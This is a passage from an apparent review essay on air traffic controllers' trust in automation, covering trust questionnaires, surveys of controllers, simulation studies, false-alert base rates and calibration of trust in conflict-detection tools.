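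Hunt suggests, as another explanation, that the controllers were so skilled they performed well whatever the software did. They may then have had little reason to change their opinion of it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making the tool itself worse, for example by having it suggest speeds that bring aircraft in a minute late even when the forecast is perfect. Scores on a good measure of underlying trust should change more in response to this fault than to an occasional bad forecast. Researchers could also check that controllers who have abandoned a tool score lower than those who still use it. Hunt included one controller who had abandoned the tool but does not report that person's scores.

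Hunt argues that the trust scores and the behaviour both concerned this automated system, because both changed in the same condition, and that the scale therefore did not measure general trust in automation. A stable score would not necessarily reflect general trust either, since a controller can have a settled opinion of a single tool.

### EUROCONTROL's trust index

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, developed a trust questionnaire for controllers called the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). SHAPE was a project on how controllers and automation work together. Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) describe the index's development in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. They chose not to use the Jian scale because they found its language emotional and thought it might influence people negatively.

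Controllers rate their overall trust in the system from 0 to 100% before and after a day of simulation. Afterwards, they also rate a tool from −5 to +5 on seven qualities, including its reliability, its accuracy and how well they understand it. They give separate ratings for their trust in the tool, the simulated system, their colleagues, other people such as pilots, and themselves.

In 2000, Goillau and colleagues tried SATI with 24 controllers in two simulations. The controllers could complete it, but many objected to rating their trust as a percentage. They said they either trusted a tool or did not, while their confidence in it could vary. When the researchers asked the 20 controllers in the second simulation about this, 78% agreed that they either trust automation or do not, and the same percentage agreed that they have various degrees of confidence in it.

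Neville Moray, a psychologist who had studied trust in industrial automation, suggested that trust may behave like a switch. A controller's confidence in a tool might rise gradually, but the controller starts to trust the tool only when that confidence passes a threshold. A controller whose threshold is 95% might therefore answer "no" when asked if they trust a tool, even if they are 80% confident in it. A study that measured general trust as a percentage and trust in the tool with a yes-or-no question would find a gap caused by the answer format.

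The controllers also warned that if a question covered a whole system, they would rate it at the level of its least trusted part. One poor conflict detector could lower the rating for all the automation on the desk, even if the controller trusted the rest. Goillau and colleagues therefore recommended a separate sheet for each tool. They also wrote a supplement in which controllers list the automated systems at their own centre and say which they use and which they trust. The answers can identify tools that controllers use but do not trust.

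The revised SATI has a yes-or-no question about trust, a percentage scale for confidence, and a question about whether the controller would handle live traffic with the tools. Nobody had tested this version when the guidelines came out, and the researchers had not been able to compare scores on the earlier version with objective measures of performance. Trust scores were low in the second simulation, which had technical problems. This suggests that SATI can detect trouble, but controllers may have been judging the simulator as much as the tools.

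### General trust as a job requirement

The FAA has considered measuring general trust when it hires controllers. *Selection of the Next Generation of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (Broach, 2013) examined which aptitudes airport tower controllers would need in 2018. The FAA expected to give its 30 largest airports new tools that would recommend runways, departure sequences and taxi routes. Broach compared the planned work with an existing list of aptitudes and identified two new ones, dispositional trust in automation and skill in navigating computer interfaces.

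Broach uses "aptitude" to mean something that people must bring to the job because the FAA will not teach it. If controllers' trust comes mostly from experience with the tools, it does not belong on the list of aptitudes. Broach acknowledges that it is unclear how much of trust comes from disposition and how much from experience, and relies on Merritt and Ilgen's luggage-screening research to support the view that disposition plays some part.

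The FAA's selection tests did not measure trust in automation. Broach recommended that the agency adapt or develop a test and then validate it against controllers' performance at work. Broach also warned that applicants may try to make a good impression on questionnaires about themselves, particularly when a job depends on the result. Trust in automation would be easy to fake, because an applicant who knows that the FAA is introducing new tools can guess which answer it wants.

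Broach does not specify how much trust the FAA should look for. Faster perception is better in a controller, other things being equal, but a controller who trusts automation too much may miss its errors, so a high score on a trust test would not necessarily be a reason to hire someone.

### When the questionnaires create the gap

If controllers averaged 5.5 out of 7 on a measure of general trust and 4 on a measure of trust in a new conflict detector, the 1.5-point gap could come entirely from how the researchers measured trust.

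The two questionnaires may contain different items. People probably agree more readily that they tend to trust machines than that a conflict detector has integrity. Even two scales for trust in automation may not be comparable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with another established scale and found that they measured different things. The same caution applies to Mirchi and colleagues' comparison of scales, which belongs with the evidence on training.

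The referents of the two measures, meaning the things their questions are about, may differ in more than name. A controller who reads "machines" may think of a dishwasher, which has an easy job and can do little harm. The same controller might give any software that predicts conflicts 4 out of 7, however good it is, because the task is difficult and mistakes are dangerous.

Questions can also differ in the period they cover. Hunt discusses a 2003 experiment by Masalonis and Parasuraman in which trained participants rated their trust higher in situations where a conflict-detection aid was more reliable. Hunt argues that they were rating the aid's accuracy in a particular scenario rather than their underlying trust. A person may score differently on a questionnaire about the last hour than on one about their usual attitude, even when their trust has not changed.

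Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, could make the gap between general trust and trust in a particular tool look smaller or larger. One controller told Goillau and colleagues that after an accident, a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they didn't trust. Controllers therefore have a reason to overstate their trust in tools they use every day, which would make a real gap look smaller. Those who want to keep a new tool out of the control room have a reason to understate their trust in it, which would exaggerate the gap.

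In a small sample, the gap may be due to chance. If the difference between each controller's two scores has a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for three controllers extends about 2.5 points either side of the average difference, so the 1.5-point gap in the example would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 30 controllers, the interval would extend only about 0.4 points either side.

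### A design that would isolate a real gap

A better study would give the same controllers the same statements and change only what the statements refer to. For example, controllers could rate "I can count on ___ when the sector is busy" with the blank filled in turn by "automation in general", "my radar display" and "the new conflict detector". The radar display serves as a check because controllers have trusted it for years. If they rate both it and the conflict detector below automation in general, the wording is probably responsible for the lower ratings.

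Researchers should vary the order of the referents, and perhaps ask about them on different days, so that controllers do not simply try to keep their answers consistent. They should hide the answers from the employer and the tool's developer. Changing the referent changes the questionnaire, so they would also need to check that answers to the statements are still related in the same way for each referent. About 34 controllers would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap, under the same assumption about the standard deviation.

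The controllers would answer the questions about trust before they first used the tool, after training and after some months of work. Ideally, half of them would get the tool later than the others, so that the researchers could separate its effects from those of other changes, such as a busy summer. The system would log how often controllers opened the tool, which advice they followed or changed, whether the advice was correct and how much traffic they had. Without the data on correctness and traffic, the researchers could mistake a fall in use for distrust when controllers were only short of time or were right to reject the advice.

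The table gives the most likely reading of some possible results.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Trust in the new tool falls with use, while general trust and trust in the radar display stay high | A real gap that came from experience with the tool |
| Trust in the new tool is low before first use, and trust in the display is high | A real gap that came from the tool's reputation |
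| Ratings of both tools are well below general trust from the start | An effect of wording, or of the greater risk in air traffic control |
| All three ratings fall together | Distrust has spread, or something else has made controllers more negative |
| Controllers stop using the tool but no rating changes | An insensitive questionnaire, or a reason for disuse other than distrust |

In the first case, the fall in trust in the new tool would show that the statements can detect a change, but it would not quite prove that they can detect a change in general trust. The researchers would need to check that separately, for example by testing whether general trust scores predict how much controllers trust a system they have only just encountered. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports a similar relationship in online experiments. People with a greater propensity to trust machines also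 tended to report more trust in the AI systems described to them, at least when those systems performed well.

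## What controllers say about automation and about the tools they use

No published study seems to have asked the same working controllers both how much they trust automation in general and how much they trust one named tool. Researchers can therefore only infer a gap between the two from separate studies, which asked different people different questions.

The Conversation's *How much should air traffic controllers trust new flight management systems* describes a 16-week course for student controllers, in which a scale measuring trust in the air traffic management system as a whole was particularly sensitive to changes in the students' trust. That system is broader than a single tool but much narrower than automation in general.

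*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) has the closest design, but its participants were maritime operators. They answered questions about their disposition towards technology, worked through two collision-avoidance scenarios and rated their trust in automation after each one. They were generally open to new systems, although some answers may have reflected concern about future technology. Their average trust hardly differed between the scenarios (p = 0.936). Researchers could repeat the study with controllers, but its results are weak evidence about air traffic control.

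### What Swedish controllers expect

*User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022), a Swedish study, reports a survey of 113 licensed controllers from area, approach and tower control, and nine workshops with a total of 35 controllers.

The survey respondents averaged 20.9 years of experience, and only one was 30 or younger. They rated the present system and future systems separately, using five-point scales for the amount of automation, safety, workload and situation awareness (a controller's grasp of what the traffic is doing and will do next).

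| What controllers rated | Expected change | t value, ignoring sign | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of automation | Up | 10.3 | 0.97 |
| Safety | Down | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| Situation awareness | Down | 16.3 | 1.53 |
| Workload | Up | 4.9 | 0.46 |

The effect sizes in the last column are the t values divided by the square root of 113. Each is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual controllers' changes. The published t value for situation awareness has the sign of an increase, but the text consistently describes a decrease, so the sign is probably an error.

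These changes are too large to come from a minority of controllers. Whatever the distribution of answers, an average fall of 1.11 standard deviations is possible only if at least 55% of controllers rated future safety lower than present safety. For situation awareness, the minimum is about 70%.

Controllers were much more positive about the tools they already had. They said medium-term conflict detection and the short-term conflict alert helped them find conflicts, saved time and made the work safer. Several wanted more automation of routine work. For instance, en-route controllers have to give every arriving aircraft an inbound clearance, and some wanted software to do it for them.

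But controllers complained about the same tools. Many thought conflict detection was helpful but "not always trustable", and workshop participants said that false alerts were sometimes frequent enough to "numb" them to warnings. One respondent said the data link to pilots sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. Controllers often double-checked the system's output, which added to their workload. Others worried that it was easy to trust the systems too much.

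The survey is an imperfect guide to controllers' opinions. Managers distributed the questionnaire, and both researchers worked for LFV, the organisation that provides air traffic control in Sweden, so some controllers may have been careful about what they wrote. Controllers with strong views may also have been more likely to respond. Svensson and Peukert report what "many" workshop participants thought but don't give numbers.

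### Is general trust high, or only trust in familiar automation?

The Swedish controllers were pessimistic about automation they had not yet seen, which one might not expect if their general trust were high. This suggests their trust may be high only for automation they know.

However, the ratings were of safety, not trust, and a controller could expect future automation to work very well and still expect safety to fall. Many of the Swedish controllers' worries were about the automation failing. They would then have to take over more traffic than they handle today, with a poorer understanding of what that traffic was doing. Even now, when something goes wrong, controllers may have to go through the complicated process of closing sectors and moving the traffic elsewhere. A highly reliable system could make failures harder to handle, since controllers would get less practice at working without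 it.

Another study found similar concerns through interviews, workshops and an online survey. One of its researchers, Dr Rieth, says in Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) that automation makes coordination easier and improves safety and efficiency, but that controllers notice a shift from active control to more passive monitoring. Controllers can dislike this shift even if they trust the software.

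Familiarity also does not explain two of the Swedish findings: controllers had used medium-term conflict detection for years and still did not fully trust it, and some wanted a tool for inbound clearances that they did not yet have. The task being automated may matter more than how familiar the tool is. Routine clearances are predictable work, while judging whether two aircraft will conflict is a large part of the controller's skill.

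But wanting a tool shows acceptance rather than trust. A controller might want help with inbound clearances and then distrust the software that provides it. The survey therefore supports the claim that controllers value much of the automation they use, including some they don't fully trust, but it doesn't establish that their general trust is high.

### Older studies of controllers' attitudes

Controllers have been wary of the next step in automation for at least 25 years. Nijhuis and colleagues reported in 1999 on RHEA, a project led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR on the future role of people in air traffic management. Svensson and Peukert list the report among the studies of what makes controllers accept and use automation. Kelly and Goillau, who co-wrote the report, later developed EUROCONTROL's trust index.

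In 2001, Hilburn and Flynn published a study of controllers' and managers' attitudes. Svensson and Peukert cite it as evidence that controllers may resist automation and be sceptical of it, and that their use of a tool depends on whether they accept it. In 2000, Hilburn assessed plans for a conflict-resolution assistant and concluded that controllers might accept a tool that gave advice as long as they still made the decisions.

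EUROCONTROL surveyed controllers across Europe for *Age, Experience and Automation in European Air Traffic Control* (2004), which examined ageing and technological change. According to Svensson and Peukert's summary, many controllers found new automation concepts hard to accept, especially when they could see no benefit. In later surveys by Bekier and colleagues and by Svensson's group, few controllers approved of tools that took decisions away from them.

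Some of the tools that Swedish controllers praised in 2022 were new or experimental when the earliest of these studies appeared. This could mean that controllers distrust every new tool until they get used to it. But control centres may have dropped or redesigned the tools that controllers never came to trust, and a survey of current tools would not include those.

The Swedish respondents also give some reason to doubt that experience removes controllers' wariness of automation. They had been in the job for almost 21 years on average, so many of them started at about the time of Hilburn and Flynn's study. They had seen a good deal of new automation introduced, and they still expected the next generation of it to make the work less safe.

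There is little evidence that the controllers' age explains their low trust. The Swedish survey had too few young controllers to compare age groups, and *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* found no statistically robust relationship between maritime operators' trust and their age or experience at sea.

### Five controllers and one prototype

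In August 2012, NASA researchers let controllers try the kind of future automation that survey respondents have to imagine. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes the simulation, which covered five high-altitude sectors from the Cleveland control centre with about twice the traffic of the time. The five participants, who each ran one sector, were FAA front-line managers with current radar certification, so their views may differ from those of the controllers they supervised.

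The software did much of what controllers do today. It showed conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. From eight minutes ahead, it could send a solution straight to the aircraft by data link if the change stayed within set limits on delay, heading, altitude and speed. It referred larger changes to the controller. For urgent conflicts, a separate function called TSAFE could suggest a turn up to three minutes before the aircraft came too close. In the last two minutes, the software could send that turn without the controller's approval.

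Controllers could stop the software from sending conflict resolutions to an aircraft by typing "NU", for "no uplinks", and selecting the aircraft. The block lasted until they lifted it or handed the aircraft to the next sector.

Over six 40-minute runs, the aircraft received 709 instructions by data link to change route, altitude or speed. The software sent 288 of these with no controller involved. But the five controllers differed greatly in how much they left to it.

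The controller of sector 49 was at one extreme, letting the software resolve most conflicts. This controller said every tool on a list either reduced their workload or increased their awareness, and reported the minimum time pressure after every run. The controller of sector 38, at the other extreme, sent the highest share of instructions before the software had started on a solution and blocked the software more often than anyone else. His blocks lasted 145 seconds on average, compared with 115 across all controllers. He wrote that he did not always trust the computer's solutions and never liked TSAFE's. Once, he saw a conflict before the software did, blocked both aircraft and "separated them my way".

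The questionnaire answers from the controller of sector 38 come closest to showing high general trust alongside low trust in one tool. Cabrall and colleagues asked who should detect conflicts, who should work out the solutions and who should carry them out. All five controllers answered each time that people and automation should share the job. The controller of sector 38 therefore favoured a much larger role for automation than it had in any control centre at the time, but he answered all three questions about TSAFE's value by saying it had none.

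This is one person's answer, and asking who should do a job does not measure trust. He may have thought that so much traffic made sharing the job unavoidable.

His low opinion of TSAFE reflected a specific flaw as well as his temperament. TSAFE could only turn aircraft, and several controllers pointed out that it was often better to stop one of them climbing. The most trusting controller, who worked sector 49, made the same complaint as the least trusting one, and had to step in before the computer turned climbing aircraft. As a group, though, the controllers still rated TSAFE's advice as fairly accurate, so a controller can think a tool is accurate and dislike its solutions.

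It is harder to tell why the two controllers used the rest of the automation so differently. Aircraft spent the longest in sector 49, where a low share of the traffic was climbing or descending. Sector 38 was narrow and had a higher share. Each controller worked the same sector in all six runs, so the researchers could not separate the controller's effect from the sector's. Their statistical tests show that the difference between sectors was consistent across runs, which would be true whether the controller or the airspace caused it.

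The airspace may not have been the whole explanation. Cabrall and colleagues considered sector 59 similar to sector 38 in how long aircraft took to cross it and how many conflicts involved climbing or descending aircraft. The sector 59 controller disapproved of several things the software did, but mostly let it do the work. He sat next to the controller of sector 49, away from the others, and may have picked up that controller's style.

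Controllers' confidence in some of the tools increased during the wider study. Their average confidence rating for the tools for testing a route change rose from 4 when they first used them to 6 in the most automated stage. But they all went through the stages in the same order, with more automation each time. Practice may have made them more confident, or the tools may have seemed more useful once there was too much traffic to manage by hand.

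### Trust contours

Colleagues who work together for years may influence each other's use of a tool much more than neighbours do, if neighbours have an influence within two days. Such influence among colleagues is a central theme of Procter and Rouncefield's fieldwork. They observed controllers at work and trainees in simulators. They also talked to 12 controllers for an average of an hour each, and to instructors at a training college.

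UK controllers work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern. Members of a watch share shortcuts and warn each other about a tool's weaknesses. One controller told the researchers that different watches use the same equipment in different ways. A controller's trust in a tool may therefore depend partly on who they work with.

Procter and Rouncefield describe trust in a tool as having contours. Controllers learn where a tool is dependable and become more careful where it isn't. One controller thought about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on". In the remaining situations, where it had caught them out before, they watched it more closely and did not fully trust it.

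That may seem to conflict with the controller who said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were spurious. The published quotations don't name the tools, so the two speakers may have been describing different ones. But both could also be right about the same tool, because real conflicts are rare enough that it can classify most pairs of aircraft correctly and still be wrong about half of those it flags. If so, controllers' trust in a tool may depend on whether they think of everything it does or only of its warnings.

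In their 2026 article, Procter and Rouncefield list the ways controllers learn when they can and can't rely on a tool. Controllers remember awkward cases that they or their colleagues have met, use what they know of how the tool works, and, when in doubt, compare it with the other tools on the desk. They can do all this whatever their opinion of automation in general.

The researchers also found that controllers adjust how they work to suit the colleague beside them. With a familiar and experienced colleague, they use more shortcuts and leave more unsaid. With a newly qualified one, they are more formal and cautious, though they still trust the colleague's training and checks. Controllers may treat a new tool in much the same way, trusting the organisation that approved it but still wanting to see how the tool performs in their own sector.

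### Is trust one attitude?

Procter and Rouncefield argue that controllers adjust their trust in technology from moment to moment, using their own experience and that of their colleagues. They object to treating this trust as binary and static.

If that is right, a single rating of a tool may not show when a controller trusts it. Two controllers could both rate a conflict detector 4 out of 7, one because they trust it only for aircraft in level cruise and the other because they trust it moderately in all phases of flight. The first would check its output only for climbing and descending aircraft, while the second would check some of its output in every phase.

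Psychologists can reasonably reply that their theories already allow for this variation, through Lee and See's concepts of functional and temporal specificity. A researcher could measure how a controller's trust varies by asking separately about cruising, climbing and descending aircraft, in good weather and bad. A controller's behaviour can also change while their attitude stays the same. A controller who has thought for ten years that a tool is poor with climbing aircraft will rely on it less whenever an aircraft starts to climb.

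I find this reply convincing for individual controllers. It also helps explain why EUROCONTROL's controllers said that they either trust a tool or don't, which at first seems to contradict the idea of contours. If trust works like a switch, as Moray suggested, a contour could mark the situations in which a controller trusts the tool. The controller could then answer yes or no for each situation without having a single answer for the tool as a whole.

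The reply is weaker where the fieldwork concerns groups. Questionnaire studies usually treat each controller's answer as independent, but members of a watch share stories and habits. If a survey covered 30 controllers from three watches of ten, and differences between watches accounted for 20% of the variation in trust, it would be about as informative as a survey of 11 controllers who each came from a different watch. Researchers can correct for this if they record which watch each person belongs to and include enough watches.

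Fieldwork with 12 controllers cannot establish how common a view is. Fieldwork is also a poor way to measure general trust, because researchers who watch people use particular tools mostly learn about those tools.

### AI and controllers' organisations

Recent surveys on AI cover systems that most controllers have never used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation professionals, including non-controllers, about eight hypothetical uses of AI. *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports an average of 4.4 out of 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance combined. That is slightly above the midpoint of 4, so it is little evidence of strong trust or strong distrust.

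EASA also found that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. How widespread rejection was depends on how many scenarios each person rejected. If everyone in that group rejected only one, each scenario would have been rejected by about 8% of all respondents on average. If they rejected all eight, the figure would be 67%. Someone who rejects one use out of eight is being selective, much like the Swedish controllers who wanted automatic clearances but not automatic decisions.

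AI in air traffic control became a political dispute in the United States in September 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would assist controllers without replacing them and would be introduced gradually under human oversight (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). A week later, Representative Don Beyer demanded an end to AI air traffic control (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, 2026). These statements aren't evidence of what controllers think, but controllers also read the news, and such claims may give a tool a reputation before they have tried it.

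Controllers' organisations have focused on how such tools are introduced and who is responsible for them. In the same month, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) and four other bodies published a white paper on managing change in air traffic management. Lepage (2026), in *Global Air Traffic Management Community Joins Forces*, calls the white paper's framework "people-centred" and argues that the system cannot be transformed one project at a time. A controller's opinion of a new tool may well depend on what else is changing in the same year, which a survey about that tool alone would miss.

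A working paper for the federation's 2025 conference is more directly about trust. IFATCA (2025) takes a favourable view of the technology in general, expecting machines to complement human talents and help people make better decisions. It then asks what skills and liability controllers will have when a machine recommends or even compels an action, and considers what AI will mean for just culture, the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes.

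A statement by a federation is not a survey of its members, and an organisation that represents controllers has reason to protect their role. Still, the liability concern the federation raises is a reason for caution unrelated to a tool's accuracy. If two aircraft come too close after a controller follows or rejects a resolution advisory, an investigator may ask the controller to justify that choice. Until controllers know how their employer and the courts would treat each case, they may be wary of a tool they believe is usually right.

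## Calibration: when low trust in a tool is correct

Controllers in one part of West Africa have good reason to distrust their short-term conflict alert. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined all 315 such alerts that one system for the region's upper airspace gave between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them and judged only two genuine, so 99.4% were false.

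In 229 of the false alerts, the system had failed to match an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, so one aircraft appeared as two in almost the same place. Diack and colleagues attribute most of the other false alerts to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left the airspace.

The system's other alerts were accurate, including one that detects conflicts further in advance, so a controller would have been right to trust them while doubting the short-term alert.

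### Calibration and resolution

Kraus et al. note that calibrated trust, which matches what a tool can do, involves neither misuse nor disuse. Controllers' trust should therefore fit the situation, and for some tools it should be lower than it is now.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in reliability. Lee and See call resolution poor when a large change in what the automation can do produces only a small change in trust.

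A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a conflict detector gives half its warnings for aircraft in level flight, where they are right 90% of the time, and half for climbing or descending aircraft, where they are right 50% of the time. The table shows how often three hypothetical controllers expect the warnings to be right.

| | Level flight | Climbing or descending | Average |
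|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that are right | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Controller A expects | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Controller B expects | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Controller C expects | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Controller B's average level of trust matches the tool's overall reliability, but B trusts the good warnings too little and the poor ones too much, and so needs to learn where the tool fails. Controller C has good resolution, because C knows where the tool does better, but trusts it too little everywhere and needs to see how often it succeeds.

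To measure resolution, researchers have to compare what people do when a tool is right with what they do when it is wrong. The 2025 experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* used an aid that recommended left or right, and measured separately how often people followed its correct and its mistaken advice.

### Alerts and silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. Most trust researchers define reliance more broadly, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this narrower sense.

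A controller can have good reason to trust a conflict-detection tool when it gives no alert but doubt it when it does, because conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, and a tool catches 95% of the conflicts but wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. Of its 590 alerts, 495 are false, while only 5 of the 9,410 pairs it doesn't flag are in conflict.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
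|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No conflict | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts (about 16%) are true, but the tool is correct for 9,405 of the 9,410 pairs it doesn't flag (about 99.95%). The same controller can therefore be right to doubt the tool's alerts and trust its silence. The tool classifies 95% of all pairs correctly, but that overall figure doesn't show how reliable either its alerts or its silence is.

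An alert that is wrong five times out of six is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given pair of aircraft is in conflict from 1% to 16%. It therefore makes sense for controllers who doubt the alerts to check them before turning an aircraft, rather than ignore them. In the West African survey, 73% of the 26 controllers said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it. The other 27% said they inhibited the alarm because it went off so often, which risked dismissing a real alert.

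The 99.95% figure can also mislead. Because 99% of pairs are not in conflict, the silence of a tool that never gave an alert would still be right 99% of the time. The share of conflicts the tool misses, here one in 20, is a better test of whether to rely on its silence. A controller who stopped looking for conflicts would leave the five missed conflicts to the short-term alert or to chance.

The right level of trust also changes with the traffic. In a quieter sector where 10 of 10,000 aircraft pairs were in conflict, the same tool would give about 500 false alerts for every 9 or 10 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. A controller who moved there from a busier sector should therefore trust the alerts less.

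Designers can make alerts more believable by requiring stronger evidence before the software issues one, but the software will then miss more conflicts. If the tool in the example caught only 80% of conflicts and wrongly flagged only 1% of other pairs, 45% of its alerts would be right instead of 16%, but it would miss 20 conflicts instead of five. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) explains that air traffic control alerts need relatively little evidence because a missed conflict does so much more harm than a false alert. Some of controllers' distrust of alerts therefore results from a sensible design decision.

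Timing involves a similar compromise. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. Software that does not know about the turn gives an alert, and a few seconds later the problem disappears. Waiting would avoid this false alert, but if neither aircraft turned, the warning might come too late.

### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

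The usual worry about false alerts is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many respond slowly to a real one or not at all. In early 2006, controllers seemed not to have responded properly to an alert in two incidents, a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. Allendoerfer and colleagues then studied alerts at American control facilities for the FAA.

Researchers matched 607 conflict alerts, from en-route centres and from facilities that handle traffic around airports, with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in the en-route centres and 44% of those around airports.

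Most of this probably wasn't disuse, though it looks like disuse on a large scale. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. Of the en-route alerts, 31% lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a controller's reaction to the alert to have ended it. Many others involved aircraft with a special status, such as military aircraft flying close together by prior arrangement. None of the alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close.

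Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which were valid by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. They recommended that the FAA make reducing them a top priority.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, recommended nearly the opposite. They studied 495 conflict alerts at en-route centres using aircraft tracks. Overall, 45% were false (range 28% to 58%). Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses took longer. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there was no cry-wolf effect and no need to change the alert software substantially. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts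 and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reported a similar analysis of 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false, and drew the same conclusion.

The two estimates, 45% and 81–87%, are compatible because they count different things. If an alert sounds after a controller has told a pilot to turn but before the aircraft responds, the alert may be true, but it is still a nuisance.

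Wickens and colleagues give good evidence that false alerts do not lead controllers to ignore all alerts. But their study covered only five facilities, so it could have missed even a fairly strong relationship between false alerts and slow responses. Every facility also had many false alerts, so the study could not show how controllers behave when alerts are nearly always right.

Both field studies also provide little evidence about the rare case that matters most, when the controller has overlooked a conflict and the alert is the only warning. In a larger sample, Allendoerfer and colleagues found no operational errors after 1,573 conflict alerts, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one error per 500 alerts.

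In 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that controllers had not seen or heard a conflict or low-altitude alert, or had not acted on it properly. These findings do not establish that false alerts were to blame, since a controller may miss an alert because the room is noisy. But false alerts can also contribute to missed alerts. In the 1990s, someone at one facility muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

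Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. This should concern designers, because controllers left more of the detection to the software when they were least able to judge whether it was right.

Evidence from driving is mixed as well. In an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), drivers ignored warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less when there were more false alarms, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

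### Imperfect aids in simulations

Simulations let researchers decide when a tool will fail, which they cannot do in a working control room. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), experienced controllers used an aid for detecting conflicts under simulated Free Flight. In this proposed system, pilots would choose their own routes, heights and speeds and take the main responsibility for staying clear of nearby aircraft.

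In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had less workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Controllers who distrusted the aid enough to search as carefully as usual should have done about as well with it as without it. The result suggests that some controllers trusted the aid too much, although using it may also have drawn their attention away from the traffic.

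*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) gives early results from a study the pair published in a journal in 2010. In the simulation, some aircraft kept themselves separated, and controllers were responsible only for the others. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance on the main task became significantly worse when the automation was imperfect.

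Controllers who used the imperfect automation also felt more confident than those with the reliable version that they could work without it. They seem to have noticed that the automation was poor, but it still affected their work. Recognising that a tool is unreliable may not fully protect a controller who has to keep using it.

Rovira and Parasuraman also compared automation that tended to miss conflicts with automation that tended to give false alarms. Performance was marginally worse with the first kind. That fits the base-rate example, in which each false alert requires a quick check while a missed conflict may go unseen.

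An imperfect aid can still be useful. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports an experiment with 24 participants in which, as the title indicates, imperfect advice on solving conflicts helped somewhat.

Some researchers have tried to find how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who found that people who rely on automation that is less than 70% reliable would do better without it. Diack and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis that associated 67% reliability with gains in performance.

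These thresholds are easy to misapply in air traffic control. The tool in the base-rate example easily meets them if reliability means the share of all pairs it classifies correctly, but falls far short of them if it means the share of alerts that are right. Designers who tell controllers that a tool is "95% reliable" may therefore lead them to trust its alerts far too much, and then to feel misled when most turn out to be false.

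### Traffic, automation and trust in an FAA simulation

An FAA simulation suggests that controllers' trust in a tool may depend on how busy they are as well as on how reliable the tool is.

In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tested 16 certified controllers from American en-route centres. Each took turns as the radar controller, who talks to the pilots, and the data controller, who assists and plans. They worked in both low and high traffic, handling a third more aircraft per minute in high traffic.

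There were also three levels of automation. At the lowest, controllers had only paper strips. With limited automation, they had an electronic list that coloured aircraft red or yellow if they might be in conflict. With full automation, they also had a graphical display and could test a route change before issuing it.

After the runs with limited or full automation, controllers rated the tool from 1 to 10 on four qualities:

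- how predictable its behaviour was
- how well it predicted the outcome of their plans for separating aircraft
- how capable it was of predicting conflicts
- how much technical knowledge it incorporated

Willems and Heiney say in their summary that trust fell as traffic rose and grew with more automation, but the statistics are weaker than this implies. The four ratings taken together differed significantly between limited and full automation (p < .05), but no single rating did after the researchers corrected for making four tests.

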